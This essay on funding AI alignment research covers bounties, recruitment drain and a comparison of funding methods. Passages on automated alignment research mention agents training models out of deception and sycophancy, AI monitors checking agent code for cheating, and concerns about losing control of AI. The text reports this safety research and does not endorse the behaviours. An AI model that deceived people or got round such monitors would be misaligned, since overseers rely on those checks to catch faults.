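Boyd Kane, an alignment researcher, wanted a method that would not depend on mentors. His proposal, which *Industrializing a small field* lists among work on the same problem, is a public website where researchers post open questions, organisations attach rewards to them, and anyone can try to answer. He argued that the limit would then be the amount of money instead of the number of people.

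Kane also liked bounties because when a company offers $10,000 for an answer, a newcomer can be fairly sure that someone thinks the question is worth asking. He had avoided some questions himself because they might be dead ends for reasons only an insider would know. A winner would also have something to show an employer, and software companies already use bounties to find staff.

But somebody has to check the answers, and if the researcher who posed the question does it, they may have to read many bad papers. Reviewers who get a share of the reward have a reason to approve weak work. A MATS mentor replied that it is hard to find questions that are both important and precise enough for a bounty, and that an hour of mentoring would probably produce more research than an hour of judging.

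We can work out when the mentor is right. Say it takes 60 hours to define a problem and 8 hours to check each submission, and that a share q of submissions are good. Then each good answer costs an expert:

60 + 8 ÷ q hours

Supervising a junior takes 112 hours. A bounty takes 84 hours if one submission in three is good and 140 if one in ten is, so the two methods take equal time when about 15% are good. ARC gave full prizes to 16% of the proposals in its ELK contest, which is close enough to 15% that a bounty could take either more or less time than supervision. This comparison doesn't count what the participants learn, and a junior who spends six months with a mentor is more likely to become a mentor.

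Kane suggested using a prediction market, where people bet on future events, instead of expert reviewers. For example, an organisation could bet that no paper answering its question will reach a certain number of citations within a year. Researchers who have written such a paper would take the other side of the bet just before publishing it, and collect the money if others cite it enough.

Awarding a prize to a paper that reaches a set number of citations would work badly in a small direction. Ten specialists who mostly cite one another can easily give a friend's paper enough citations to qualify, while a good answer from a stranger may go unread. A higher threshold would prevent some cheating, but perhaps no paper in a small direction could reach it. The winner would also wait a year for the money.

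Even when a funding decision is quick, researchers need an income while they work. One researcher seeking alignment funding said they could accept a grant at £40,000 a year with a likely bonus of £20,000 after nine months. They could not work unpaid for nine months in the hope of £60,000, because they would have nothing if they failed or someone else succeeded first. Large bounties therefore favour people with savings or another job.

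Bounties should work best where results are easy to check. In computer security, a company can test a reported flaw directly. An interpretability bounty could reward an input that makes a published explanation of a network fail, since anyone can run the test. In agent foundations, a bounty would mostly suit theorems that someone has already stated precisely, since a computer can then check the proof.

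### Does recruiting for one direction drain another?

Most of these methods can backfire if the new recruits were already doing alignment research. Resolution, for example, has founders from AISI's Alignment Team and Timaeus, and hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. It acknowledges that a shortage of experienced founders is one constraint on funding, and that it may worsen the shortage by trying to hire the same people.

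Resolution also has no current plans to hire researchers who still need much mentoring. Suppose ten mentors join such an organisation and stop supervising, and nobody else takes on their juniors. In the earlier example, a mentor with three juniors produced 30% more than a mentor working alone, so the ten would have to be 30% more productive at the new organisation to make up for the lost work. The field would also lose 30 training places, which would have produced about two new mentors a year.

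Resolution argues that the gain will be larger than that. Its founders think people working on different theories will help each other more if they talk every day instead of every six months. For example, debate between AI systems may be safe in theory if both systems play perfectly, but someone who understands training has to work out whether training can produce systems that do. A larger organisation can also afford the security that AI companies may demand before they share their newest models. Resolution intends to make some grants to outside researchers and has asked for ideas on creating positions for younger researchers.

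Coefficient Giving clearly found this convincing. Its chief executive called the grant "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026), and the grant was confirmed only six weeks after the first conversation, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The grant's hiring condition protects Coefficient Giving if Resolution can't find enough people, but it doesn't protect other alignment groups from losing researchers to Resolution, because hiring those researchers also counts as a success.

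Starting Resolution may have set back the Alignment Project. AISI lost several of the people who ran the fund, and within about two months it no longer expected to hold the second round. Something else could explain this, such as a change in the government's priorities. But if the departures were the reason, starting Resolution meant losing dozens of grants that might have brought more economists, physicists and mathematicians into alignment.

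The size of the drain depends mainly on where recruits come from. Suppose a direction recruits N people, and a share s of them leave other alignment work. If each person's work is worth v₁ in the new direction and v₀ in the old one, then:

net gain = N × (v₁ − s × v₀)

If the two directions are equally valuable, the field gains the equivalent of two people when eight of ten recruits come from other alignment groups, and nine when only one does. If the new direction is twice as valuable, the move is worthwhile even if all ten come from those groups. The objection is therefore strongest when a funder expands several similar directions at once and their groups all advertise to the same researchers. It is much weaker for Bergemann and Morris, or for a pure mathematician like Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured post to lead research at Timaeus.

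The formula doesn't account for replacing mentors who leave. A large interpretability team that loses a mentor can probably promote or hire another within a year, but the damage may last much longer when a direction with only four mentors loses one. Funders who recruit within the field should therefore try not to take people from the smallest directions, and could ask new organisations to report where each senior recruit came from.

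### Comparing the methods

The costs below are this section's invented estimates wherever no real programme has published a figure. "Drain" means the risk of taking people from other alignment work.

| Method | Scarce input it supplies | Time to take effect | Cost | Evidence so far | Drain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open call | researchers and projects the funder didn't know | about 7 months to an award | £450,000 per project | many more applicants than awards; few results yet | low if newcomers win |
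| Recruiting founders | leaders for missing projects | 9 to 18 months to test an idea | $200,000 to $2 million at first | no results yet | high if founders are alignment researchers |
| Mathematicians' institute | experienced theorists | months to hire, perhaps a year or more to learn the subject | $250,000 per person a year | hiring targets only | low |
| Dedicated programme | a reason to enter a subject, shared problems and tools | several years | £59 million for ARIA's | teams formed; no count of who stays | low |
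| Research managers | mentors' hours | a few months | $190,000 per added junior | in use at MATS, but no trial | low |
| Teaching relief | mentors' hours | next academic year | $210,000 per added junior | no trial | none |
| Visiting posts | new mentors | 6 months or more | $500,000 to $1.25 million per mentor | no trial | low |
| Multi-year grants | mentors who stay | from the first renewal avoided | no extra budget, less freedom for the funder | only the growth model | none |
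| Bounties | answers to precise questions | weeks to a year | the reward and 8 hours per submission | 16% of ELK proposals won a full prize | low |

Methods that free mentors' time are the cheapest and hardly take people from anyone else, but they can't absorb a large grant. Suppose the invented direction hires two research managers, invites four visitors for six months each and gives two outside founders $1 million each. Together with its existing work, this would cost about $7.8 million in the first year, almost twice what the direction could use before but well under half of the $20 million the funder offered in the original example.

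## Can AI systems do the work of the missing researchers?

The invented direction could use $7.8 million of the $20 million on offer, leaving $12.2 million that a funder might hope to spend on computing power. If AI systems can do research, a funder can buy research without waiting for more researchers, and a shortage of mentors should matter less.

*There should be USD100M grants to automate AI safety*, a post by a member of Apollo Research, urges funders to encourage safety projects that can each spend $100 million or more on automated research. The money would pay for computing power or access to AI companies' models. The post suggests funders aim for $1 billion to $50 billion a year across the field over the next two to three years.

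Spending the money on AI research agents would be easy. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) puts the cost of running one agent at about $4 an hour, not counting the chips for its experiments. At that price, $12.2 million would keep about 350 agents running all year. Whether their work would meet the funding bar depends on how well they can replace people in doing the research, supervising it, choosing problems and judging results.

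### Ten failures with a score

Chen, a fellow, and Kirchner worked at Anthropic, and Wen worked at Berkeley. They gave their agents the well-defined job of training a small open model out of one kind of bad behaviour. They chose ten kinds, including deception, giving in to harmful requests, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each one, they picked three to five tests on which the agents had to improve the model's results.

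Four agents first surveyed the published research. Then five more, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. After an AI monitor checked the code for cheating, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agent posted it where the other four could build on it.

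The score for each test is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

If a model goes from 40% to 70% on a test, the method has closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the tests with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. A method that closes 50%, 50% and 8% of the gap on three tests scores 27%, compared with 36% under an ordinary average. They also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

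For all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate trial, an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 worked for 60 hours on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The agent raised the model's score to 65% in a simulated audit that covered only the same ten failures. That is close to the 72% that the released version reached after Anthropic's full alignment training.

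For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers submitted one idea without seeing how it scored, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure and learned from each result. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. A fairer test would let the researchers try again, but at eight hours an attempt, 150 attempts would take one researcher 30 working weeks. The agents' ability to make that many attempts is a real advantage, even if their ideas are no better than the researchers'.

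Another result is more directly relevant to the mentor shortage. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own starting point in 30 others. Both groups did about equally well, so the agents didn't need an experienced person to suggest where to start. But people had already chosen the failures, validated the tests and written the papers the agents drew on. In the sycophancy runs, 98% of the methods were versions of one approach that builds on earlier published work.

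The supply of validated alignment tests limits how much money such projects can use. Five agents searching for 48 hours cost less than $1,000, so $100 million would pay for about 100,000 such searches, or 10,000 if chips and other costs made each one ten times as expensive. Nobody has 10,000 sets of validated alignment tests. Searches that target harder failures could use more money each, because some of these failures may appear only when a model works for days, and testing for them would require long, expensive runs.

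### Two open-ended questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the main research question from each of two unpublished papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. Neither question came with a score to improve. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's data no longer resemble what it was built for. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for using the model and a separate budget for chips. One author from each original paper then graded the result like a conference submission.

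The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. But both graders firmly rejected the papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The graders thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early ones. The agents then dropped these ideas after small, weak experiments and settled for something less interesting. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose its method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the work.

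Both agents also left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, so a larger budget would not have fixed the papers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which used up the same budget in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves out of control. But the graders complained about basic faults that a friendlier reader would probably have noticed too, such as drawing a sweeping conclusion from a few failed attempts.

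### Can newer models choose what to work on?

Later models are better at designing experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts the same eight machine-learning problems. An AI programmer wrote the code for both, so the test measured only how well they chose experiments and learned from the results. To reach the same score, the best expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about 30 times the cost.

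That weakens any claim that experimental judgement is beyond AI systems. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems, and each had a score and quick feedback.

In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) let six models choose their own experiments after reading a recent paper. Of 415 proposals, AI judges rated 194 sound, valuable and new, but only about 5% of the experiments opened a new direction. The models also ranked their proposals before anyone ran them. The top-ranked proposal turned out to be the most valuable more often than a random pick would, but Kanke found no evidence that choosing it was better than taking the proposal the model had written first. So an agent can give a mentor many decent ideas without giving much help in choosing between them.

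The best evidence for alignment itself comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had strong views. The best model agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. *TASTE* estimates that another researcher would agree 77% of the time. With so few pairs, the models' scores are uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. The researchers also found the task hard, and agreed with each other only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals and dropped the less confident judgements.

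AI systems also judge research proposals too generously, at least according to Kanke's summary of *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test built from 1,099 machine-learning proposals. A funder that replaced its grantmakers with such a model would probably approve too many proposals.

People also still play a pivotal part in creating benchmarks, especially in coming up with ideas, according to *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which studied how humans direct agents in this work. A funder therefore can't yet count on agents to create, without human help, the kind of benchmarks that made the agents in Chen's study so effective.

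### Who supervises the agents?

Agents may need less training than juniors, but somebody has to check their work. Employers told MATS Research in interviews that senior engineers get far more out of AI tools than juniors do. Experienced engineers notice when the generated code is poorly designed and tell the tool how to fix it, while juniors often accept the code and someone has to rewrite it later. Nobody measured this difference, but it fits the results from open-ended research, where the agents lacked judgement more than technical skill.

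The employers expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. That would save mentors' time now but leave fewer people to replace them. If agents took half of the junior places in the growth model, each mentor would train 1.5 people instead of three. The number of mentors would then grow by less than 5% a year instead of 13%, and would take more than fifteen years to double. This slower growth matters a great deal unless AI systems can replace mentors within a few years.

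AI companies already have more agent labour than their staff can direct. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. Anthropic staff read only about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts that the company's automated monitors flag each week. People still set the overall research direction. Pistillo and colleagues, who worry about losing control of AI, expect competition to push companies into handing more decisions to AI systems.

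A formula known as Amdahl's law shows how much the remaining human work matters. Let h be the share of a project's time that only people can do, and s the number of times faster that agents do everything else. Then:

speed-up = 1 ÷ [h + (1 − h) ÷ s]

If people have to do 30% of the work and agents do the rest ten times faster, the project goes 2.7 times faster. Even infinitely fast agents could not make it more than 3.3 times faster.

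Checking can take up much of that human share. Spending eight hours on each of the 150 methods the agents tried for one alignment failure would take an expert 1,200 hours, more than three times what a mentor in the earlier example has for supervision in six months. An automatic score removes most of this work, but not every task has one.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls tasks "crisp" when experts can reliably agree on whether an answer is right, and "fuzzy" when they can't. Writing code for an experiment is crisp, while deciding what the experiment implies about a more capable future AI system is fuzzy. People may make systematic errors in judging those implications, and training an agent to satisfy human reviewers can then produce mistakes that the reviewers are unlikely to notice. Irving, of Resolution, co-wrote the paper.

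Using more agents doesn't solve this, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three studies each conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a thousand. If all three depend on the same assumption and are wrong only when it is false, the chance is one in ten. A direction with ten specialists already has trouble finding independent reviewers, and a thousand copies of one model may add the equivalent of only one more.

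Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human researchers share assumptions too. But they worry that errors in automated work will be harder to find, and that alignment researchers can't safely deploy a dangerous system to find out whether they were right.

### The gap between directions

AI agents should help most where much of the work is engineering and a test can measure progress. Parts of interpretability fit this description, but agent foundations has no such test.

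Suppose people have to do 30% of the work in an interpretability project, as in the example above, and 90% in an agent foundations project. The same agents would make the agent foundations project only 1.1 times as fast. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why the direction with more engineering would progress much faster, even if both had the same number of mentors. It would also have more results to show funders and newcomers.

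As agents make engineering abundant, an additional person who can choose good problems becomes more valuable, so a funder shouldn't conclude that the slower direction deserves less money. In the earlier formula with σ = 1, quadrupling everything except mentors doubles the return on the next mentor. If conceptual questions limit what we can learn from all the experiments, someone who can answer one may be more valuable than before, even though agents barely speed up that person's own work.

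### Mathematics as an exception

Mathematics is conceptual, but a computer can check some of it. A program can verify every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

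If each manuscript took eight hours to read, the six mentors in the invented direction would need about 17 months of their supervision time to read all 722. The mentors can skip the argument when a proof is written in Lean, but they still have to read the theorem's statement and definitions. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every action an agent takes is safe even if this were true only because the definitions allow the agent no actions.

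A Lean proof also doesn't show whether a theorem, such as Löb's, matters for alignment. Cryptographic and complexity-theoretic approaches may therefore benefit from AI systems sooner than agent foundations. Researchers using these approaches more often start from an agreed definition, such as a judge limited to polynomial-time computation, and can give an AI agent a precise statement to prove. ARC's attempt to make its heuristic about independence mathematically exact could also produce such statements.

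Proofs that take little effort to produce could still change how people work in agent foundations. A researcher choosing between five formal models of an agent could ask an AI system to derive the main consequences of each before spending a year on one. Bad choices would then waste less time, though the researcher would still have to choose the model.

### What models assume about computing power

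Some economic models treat safety research as a product of computing power. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes an AI company that divides its computing power among serving customers, making its models more capable, and making them safer. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces the monthly risk of permanently losing control of AI.

In Gan's example, a company starts by devoting half of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and the rest to customers. The risk figures, including a 75% chance of catastrophe if development goes ahead at full speed, are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The final system's risk is about 57 times the limit Gan sets, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times. Gan assumes that each halving takes 2.9 months if the company devotes all its computing power to safety.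 At that rate, the safety research takes about 17 months, and the company has at most 30 months to finish development.

If safety research were half as productive, the same work would take about 34 months and miss the deadline. Gan stresses that nobody has measured this productivity. The equation for safety knowledge also has no term for researchers, so it can't show whether a lack of mentors would stop the company from using the computing power well. Such a shortage would appear only as lower productivity.

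*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, examines where the extra computing power should come from and when to use it. In its main example, taking some from an AI company's customers reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Under most of the paper's assumptions, the company should do more of the safety work early, because early knowledge protects every later model. These percentages follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts. A charity that rents computing power also can't move it away from a company's customers.

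### Spending now or waiting

Older models of when to spend differ widely. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a simple model to recommend spending 5% of the available money a year if powerful AI is about a decade away. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* arrives at an average of about 12% a year over this decade in an intermediate scenario. Good Ventures' expected $1 billion of AI grants in 2026 is about a tenth of its assets, so its spending rate is already between the two. The first post notes that its model ignores that money can't instantly produce more research, which is the main difficulty for a small direction.

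Some people would wait because they expect AI systems to do most alignment research later. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* discusses the view that most of the relevant work will happen at "crunch time" and that today's work is marginal. Whether today's work is marginal depends on how human and AI research combine. Suppose people have done 10 units of work and AI systems later do 1,000. If the two add up, one more human unit raises the total by 0.1%. If AI systems instead multiply the human work by 100, one more unit raises the total by 10%. Running experiments is closer to the additive case, and finding the right question is closer to the multiplicative one.

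A funder can therefore treat the two kinds of spending differently. Agents' labour is quickly getting cheaper. On Jaffe and Sherburn's measure of computing time saved, the best models have doubled their performance about every three months since December 2025, though their final scores have doubled only about every 14.6 months. So buying years of agent time in advance makes little sense, and experiments whose results nobody needs yet can wait.

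Good tests, precise problems and experienced people take longer to produce, and they make later work by AI agents more useful. Pistillo and colleagues report that leading AI companies expect AI systems to take over their AI research completely in 2027 or 2028. A junior who starts a three-year apprenticeship now would finish after that, so funders should favour recruiting established researchers if they believe the companies. However, the companies have reasons to sound confident, and a direction that stopped training people would have few mentors left if the companies were wrong.

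A sensible start might be to spend $1 million or $2 million of the $12.2 million on writing tests and stating problems precisely, and to try agents on each problem as it is ready. The funder could keep the rest until the mentors have seen which problems the agents can solve and how long the answers take to check.

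## How can one tell a capacity limit from misallocation?

A funder who leaves most of the $12.2 million unspent is assuming that the direction can't use it yet. If that assumption is wrong, the funder may never find out, because a shortage of money and a shortage of mentors both prevent hiring. Some observations help to tell the two apart, though all of them have other possible explanations.

### Signs to look for

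| Observation | If capacity is the limit | If funders have misallocated money |
|---|---|---|
| Grants already made | money is left over from jobs that groups couldn't fill | groups spend on schedule and ask for more |
| Pay | rises much faster than staff numbers | rises less than staff numbers |
| Rejected applicants | funders doubted their work | funders liked their work but ran out of money, or misjudged it |
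| Hiring plans | vague, or several groups name the same person | each group can name someone different who would start soon |
| A larger or longer offer | attracts the same few people | attracts capable people who had not applied before |

Unspent money may simply be a careful nonprofit's reserve. Comparing the hires a group planned with the hires it made, and finding out why they differ, is more useful. A group that interviewed forty people and found nobody suitable has a different problem from one whose grant arrived after the candidates had taken other jobs. Resolution will provide a public example, since $52 million of its grant depends partly on hiring.

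Pay is informative when funding rises quickly. If spending on pay in a direction doubles but staff numbers rise by only 10%, average pay has risen by 82%, and most of the new money is going to existing staff. A funder should also check whether the raises kept people from leaving.

Refusals for lack of money are strong evidence, but outsiders rarely see them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has published a list of organisations that would have received more if it had given away another $5 million or $10 million. This comes close to directly measuring what the next dollar would buy. Todd (2024) warns in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* that the list is not very reliable, because he and the fund's other recommenders put less effort into grants they were not going to make.

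Mowshowitz suggests asking why other donors have passed over an opportunity. If they have never heard of it, a donor who knows the people involved has an advantage. If they looked closely and said no, they may have noticed a problem the donor missed.

Hiring plans are easy to write, and an applicant who wants a larger grant has a reason to write an ambitious one. A funder can ask for the planned hires' names and start dates, then check whether several groups are counting on the same people.

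A real offer is the best test, because the funder can change the terms and see who responds. Suppose a funder offers $300,000 for one year and gets four strong applicants. It then offers the same yearly amount for five years and gets twelve. The other eight existed all along but would not leave a secure job for a one-year grant. If the longer offer attracts only five, the direction is probably short of people. The funder spends little beyond staff time if nobody accepts, but it has to be willing to pay anyone who does.

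### Why few applications prove little

People don't apply to funders they expect to reject them. Suppose a full application takes 40 hours, which a researcher values at $3,000, and winning would be worth $20,000 more to them than their next-best option. Applying is worthwhile only if their chance of winning is above 15%. If a direction has twenty capable people who each think their chance is 5%, none of them will apply, and the funder may conclude that nobody works on the subject.

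In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy asked for only 300 words at first, so the effort of applying can't have put off many people, but its advice to avoid topics marked with a dagger probably did. A researcher with one idea about interpretability and another about the theory of agency would sensibly have submitted the interpretability idea. Open Philanthropy would then have seen less interest in theory than there was, even though the researcher was ready to do either project.

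Receiving few applications is only weak evidence of a capacity limit. Suppose a funder starts out thinking that a capacity limit and misallocation are equally likely. It would see few applications 90% of the time if the direction lacked people, and 70% of the time if the direction had people who expected a refusal. Seeing few applications should then raise the funder's estimate of the chance of a capacity limit from 50% to 90 ÷ (90 + 70), or 56%. It would learn more if it made firm five-year offers to suitable researchers and none of them accepted. If that would happen 80% of the time under a capacity limit and 20% of the time under misallocation, the estimate should rise from the same 50% starting point to 80%.

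Funders can also search for projects themselves. Favaloro and his colleagues at Open Philanthropy did this, with disappointing results. Their search is better evidence than a count of applications, but they were looking for "shovel-ready" grants, and a direction that needs two years of recruiting before it can use much money has hardly any of those.

### Five organisations and $10 million

The commenter who challenged Muehlhauser in May 2026 was Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and has sometimes recommended grants for SFF. In the discussion under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, he named five groups that could absorb an extra $10 million:

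- Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems
- Apollo Research and METR, which test AI models
- MATS, the training programme
- Tarbell, which supports journalists who cover AI

Alexander didn't make clear whether he meant $10 million each or in total, and he called the list a quick proof of concept. Another commenter, Julia Wise, pointed out that Coefficient Giving had funded almost everything on it, mostly within the past year, though perhaps not at the level Alexander had in mind.

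Alexander and Muehlhauser also used different standards. Alexander claimed only that the spending would be "net positive in expectation", while Muehlhauser had to decide whether it met Coefficient Giving's bar for funding. Giving $10 million to one of these groups would be net positive if it produced $12 million worth of benefit, but a funder should still refuse if the same money would produce $30 million worth elsewhere. Alexander could therefore be right about all five groups without having found a funding mistake.

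Muehlhauser's four reasons for unfilled gaps point to different limits, and an outsider could check some of them.

| Reason for the gap | Whose limit | What an outsider might see | What would close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group wants other donors | the supply of other donors | the group caps what it takes from Coefficient Giving | another large donor |
| The extra work is below the bar | the organisation's, at that bar | only funders with lower bars, or different views, give more | a better project or a lower bar |
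| The funder looked too recently | the funder's staff | a larger grant at the next renewal | quick top-ups between renewals |
| The group is in a queue | the funder's staff | months without a decision | more grantmakers |

A queue can cause misallocation even if nobody has misjudged the research, because good work goes unfunded while money sits unspent. One reader suggested that Coefficient Giving tell SFF why each applicant went unfunded. That would help a great deal, since SFF could fill gaps caused by queues and be more careful with projects that Coefficient Giving had reviewed and rejected.

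Four of the five groups were also on a list of funding ideas that Todd published seventeen months earlier. Funders may have ignored them for all that time, but fast-growing groups often have a funding gap even if every donor acts promptly. METR's computing budget, for example, was growing very quickly when Todd wrote.

None of the five specialises in agent foundations or cryptography, so we can learn little about neglected directions from the dispute. A funder could give each of the five $10 million and leave those directions as short of money as before.

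### From surplus to shortage and back

The argument over money and people is at least a decade old. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and AI safety is one of its main causes. In *Is effective altruism growing?*, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours (2021) estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to the movement's causes and were giving away about $420 million a year, roughly 1% of that. Committed money had grown by about 37% a year since 2015. The number of active members, about 7,400, had grown by 14% in the latest year.

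80,000 Hours illustrated the surplus with rough numbers. If donors employed 30% of 7,500 people at $100,000 each, they would spend $225 million a year. If $50 billion can pay out 2% a year indefinitely, it provides $1 billion a year, leaving $775 million. The scarce people were those who could find uses for large sums, run big projects or evaluate grants.

About $16.5 billion of the committed money belonged to the founders of FTX, and 80,000 Hours warned that the company could easily lose 80% of its value. FTX collapsed in November 2022. Without the founders' share, the example still has a surplus of $445 million a year, but alignment researchers were short of money by mid-2023. *Alignment grantmaking is funding limited right now* reported that Lightspeed Grants had received far more promising applications than it could fund. The Long-Term Future Fund also had too little money for all the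 grants it wanted to make. The post relied mostly on word of mouth, and its writer was not a grantmaker.

Alignment research can be short of money even when the calculation shows a surplus. A billionaire's shares help an alignment researcher only after the billionaire has chosen to support alignment, sold some of the shares and found someone to approve the grant. The calculation also covered every cause, including malaria and farm animals.

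Some founders in 2023 blamed a lack of organisations rather than a lack of money. Hobbhahn (2023) was one of them, in *There should be more AI safety orgs*, though he admitted that he was biased because he had just started one.

By late 2024 the complaint had changed to uneven funding. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (22tom, 2024) counted $28 million in technical AI safety grants from Open Philanthropy that year and found that 68% went to evaluations and benchmarks. That left about $9 million for everything else, including interpretability. Todd wrote that more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came from Good Ventures, which had stopped supporting several kinds of work. He guessed that groups doing the kinds of work it had dropped could reach only about a quarter of philanthropic funding. He estimated that these groups had faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times as high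 as other groups did in SFF's latest round.

If that estimate is right, funding was misallocated in the strict sense, because moving $1 million from work that barely cleared Good Ventures' bar to work that barely missed SFF's would produce 1.5 to 3 times as much benefit. But Todd was comparing very different things, including think tanks, school outreach and research, and someone with other priorities might reverse the ranking. SFF did respond to what its recommenders saw, giving more than $19 million when it had planned to give $5 million to $15 million. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that the post had convinced him to sell $200,000 more of his OpenAI shares to donate quickly.

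Mowshowitz offers a cleaner comparison because he advised the same fund each time. He found too few good applicants in 2021, but by 2024 there were already plenty. He may have lowered his standards, but the number of groups had also grown.

The surplus is back in 2026, and funders again complain that there are too few grantmakers. Hazell thinks more grantmakers would also bring in more money, so a shortage of staff can look like a shortage of funds. Even more money may be coming. Kling (2026), in *Nonprofit Links, 6/23/2026*, quotes Nan Ransohoff's estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees intend to give an extra $37 billion a year across all causes. Kling, an economist, would prefer that they invest it in businesses.

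The technical workforce doubled between 2022 and 2025, while the consensus on what the field lacked shifted from people to money and then partly back. Claims that the field lacks people therefore depend heavily on how much money is available at the time. A funder who decides when money is plentiful that a direction can't use more should check how much it could have used when money was scarce.

### When low funding caused the low capacity

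Even if every sign points to a capacity limit, funders may have caused it by giving too little some years earlier. The invented direction has six mentors and grows by 13% a year when it can fill all its junior places. After five years it would have eleven mentors and could use $7.7 million a year. If it could afford to fill only half the places, it would grow by less than 5% a year, and after five years it would have seven or eight mentors and could use about $5.2 million a year. A funder who measured its capacity then would find little room for more money and might conclude that the low funding had been about right.

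Cohen and Levinthal described a similar trap for companies in their 1990 paper. A firm that starts late pays more to catch up, even if it notices what it is missing, because its staff lack the earlier knowledge that the new work builds on. They concluded that such a firm may never catch up, however valuable the subject becomes.

An alignment funder can make the same mistake. If nobody on its staff understands agent foundations, it may not notice when the work becomes more promising. Pauses in funding can also do lasting damage. According to 80,000 Hours, Open Philanthropy kept its total giving, across all causes, at $200 million to $300 million a year for several years from 2017, partly to build up its own staff. When money ran short in 2023, *Alignment grantmaking is funding limited right now* noted that grantmakers saw much less sense in grants for training and recruitment. That was reasonable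 for a funder with too many good applicants, but it also meant fewer potential mentors three years later.

"Never" is too strong for a research direction, though, because a direction can recruit people who learned the necessary skills elsewhere. Alzheimer's research brought in about 156 established scientists from other subjects in four years. The argument also applies equally well to bad ideas. Advocates of any unfunded direction could say it would be thriving if someone had funded it, and most would be wrong.

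### Is it too late to build?

Someone who accepts this history may still reply that building now would take too long, or would cost other directions too much. Whether they are right depends mostly on a few quantities. Let T be the number of years in which new research can still affect how people build advanced AI, and D the delay before new mentors are productive. Let S be the extra money the direction can then use each year, and r the return on each of those dollars, with the funding bar set at 1. Finally, let F be the cost of building, minus the value of any research done along the way. Building is worthwhile if:

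(T − D) × S × (r − 1) > F

Suppose a funder wants three more mentors for the invented direction, which would let it use an extra $2.1 million a year. The funder could invite twelve established researchers from nearby subjects for six months each, for $1.5 million in total. If three stay and need time to learn the subject, they could start mentoring after about two years. Or the funder could pay for fifteen doctorates at $100,000 a year for five years, for $7.5 million in total. If one student in five becomes a mentor straight after graduating, the funder would get its three mentors after five years. If the students' own research is worth half the money spent on the doctorates, the net cost would be $3.75 million.

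The table shows how many years have to remain for each plan to break even.

| Return on the extra research, relative to the bar | Recruiting researchers | Training students |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 9.1 years | 22.9 years |
| 1.5 times | 3.4 years | 8.6 years |
| 3 times | 2.4 years | 5.9 years |
| below 1 | never | never |

If powerful AI is five years away, then at 1.5 times the bar, "it takes too long" is a good objection to paying for doctorates but not to recruiting. A funder who expects AI systems to take over all alignment research within two years should fund neither, unless those systems will build on what people have worked out by then.

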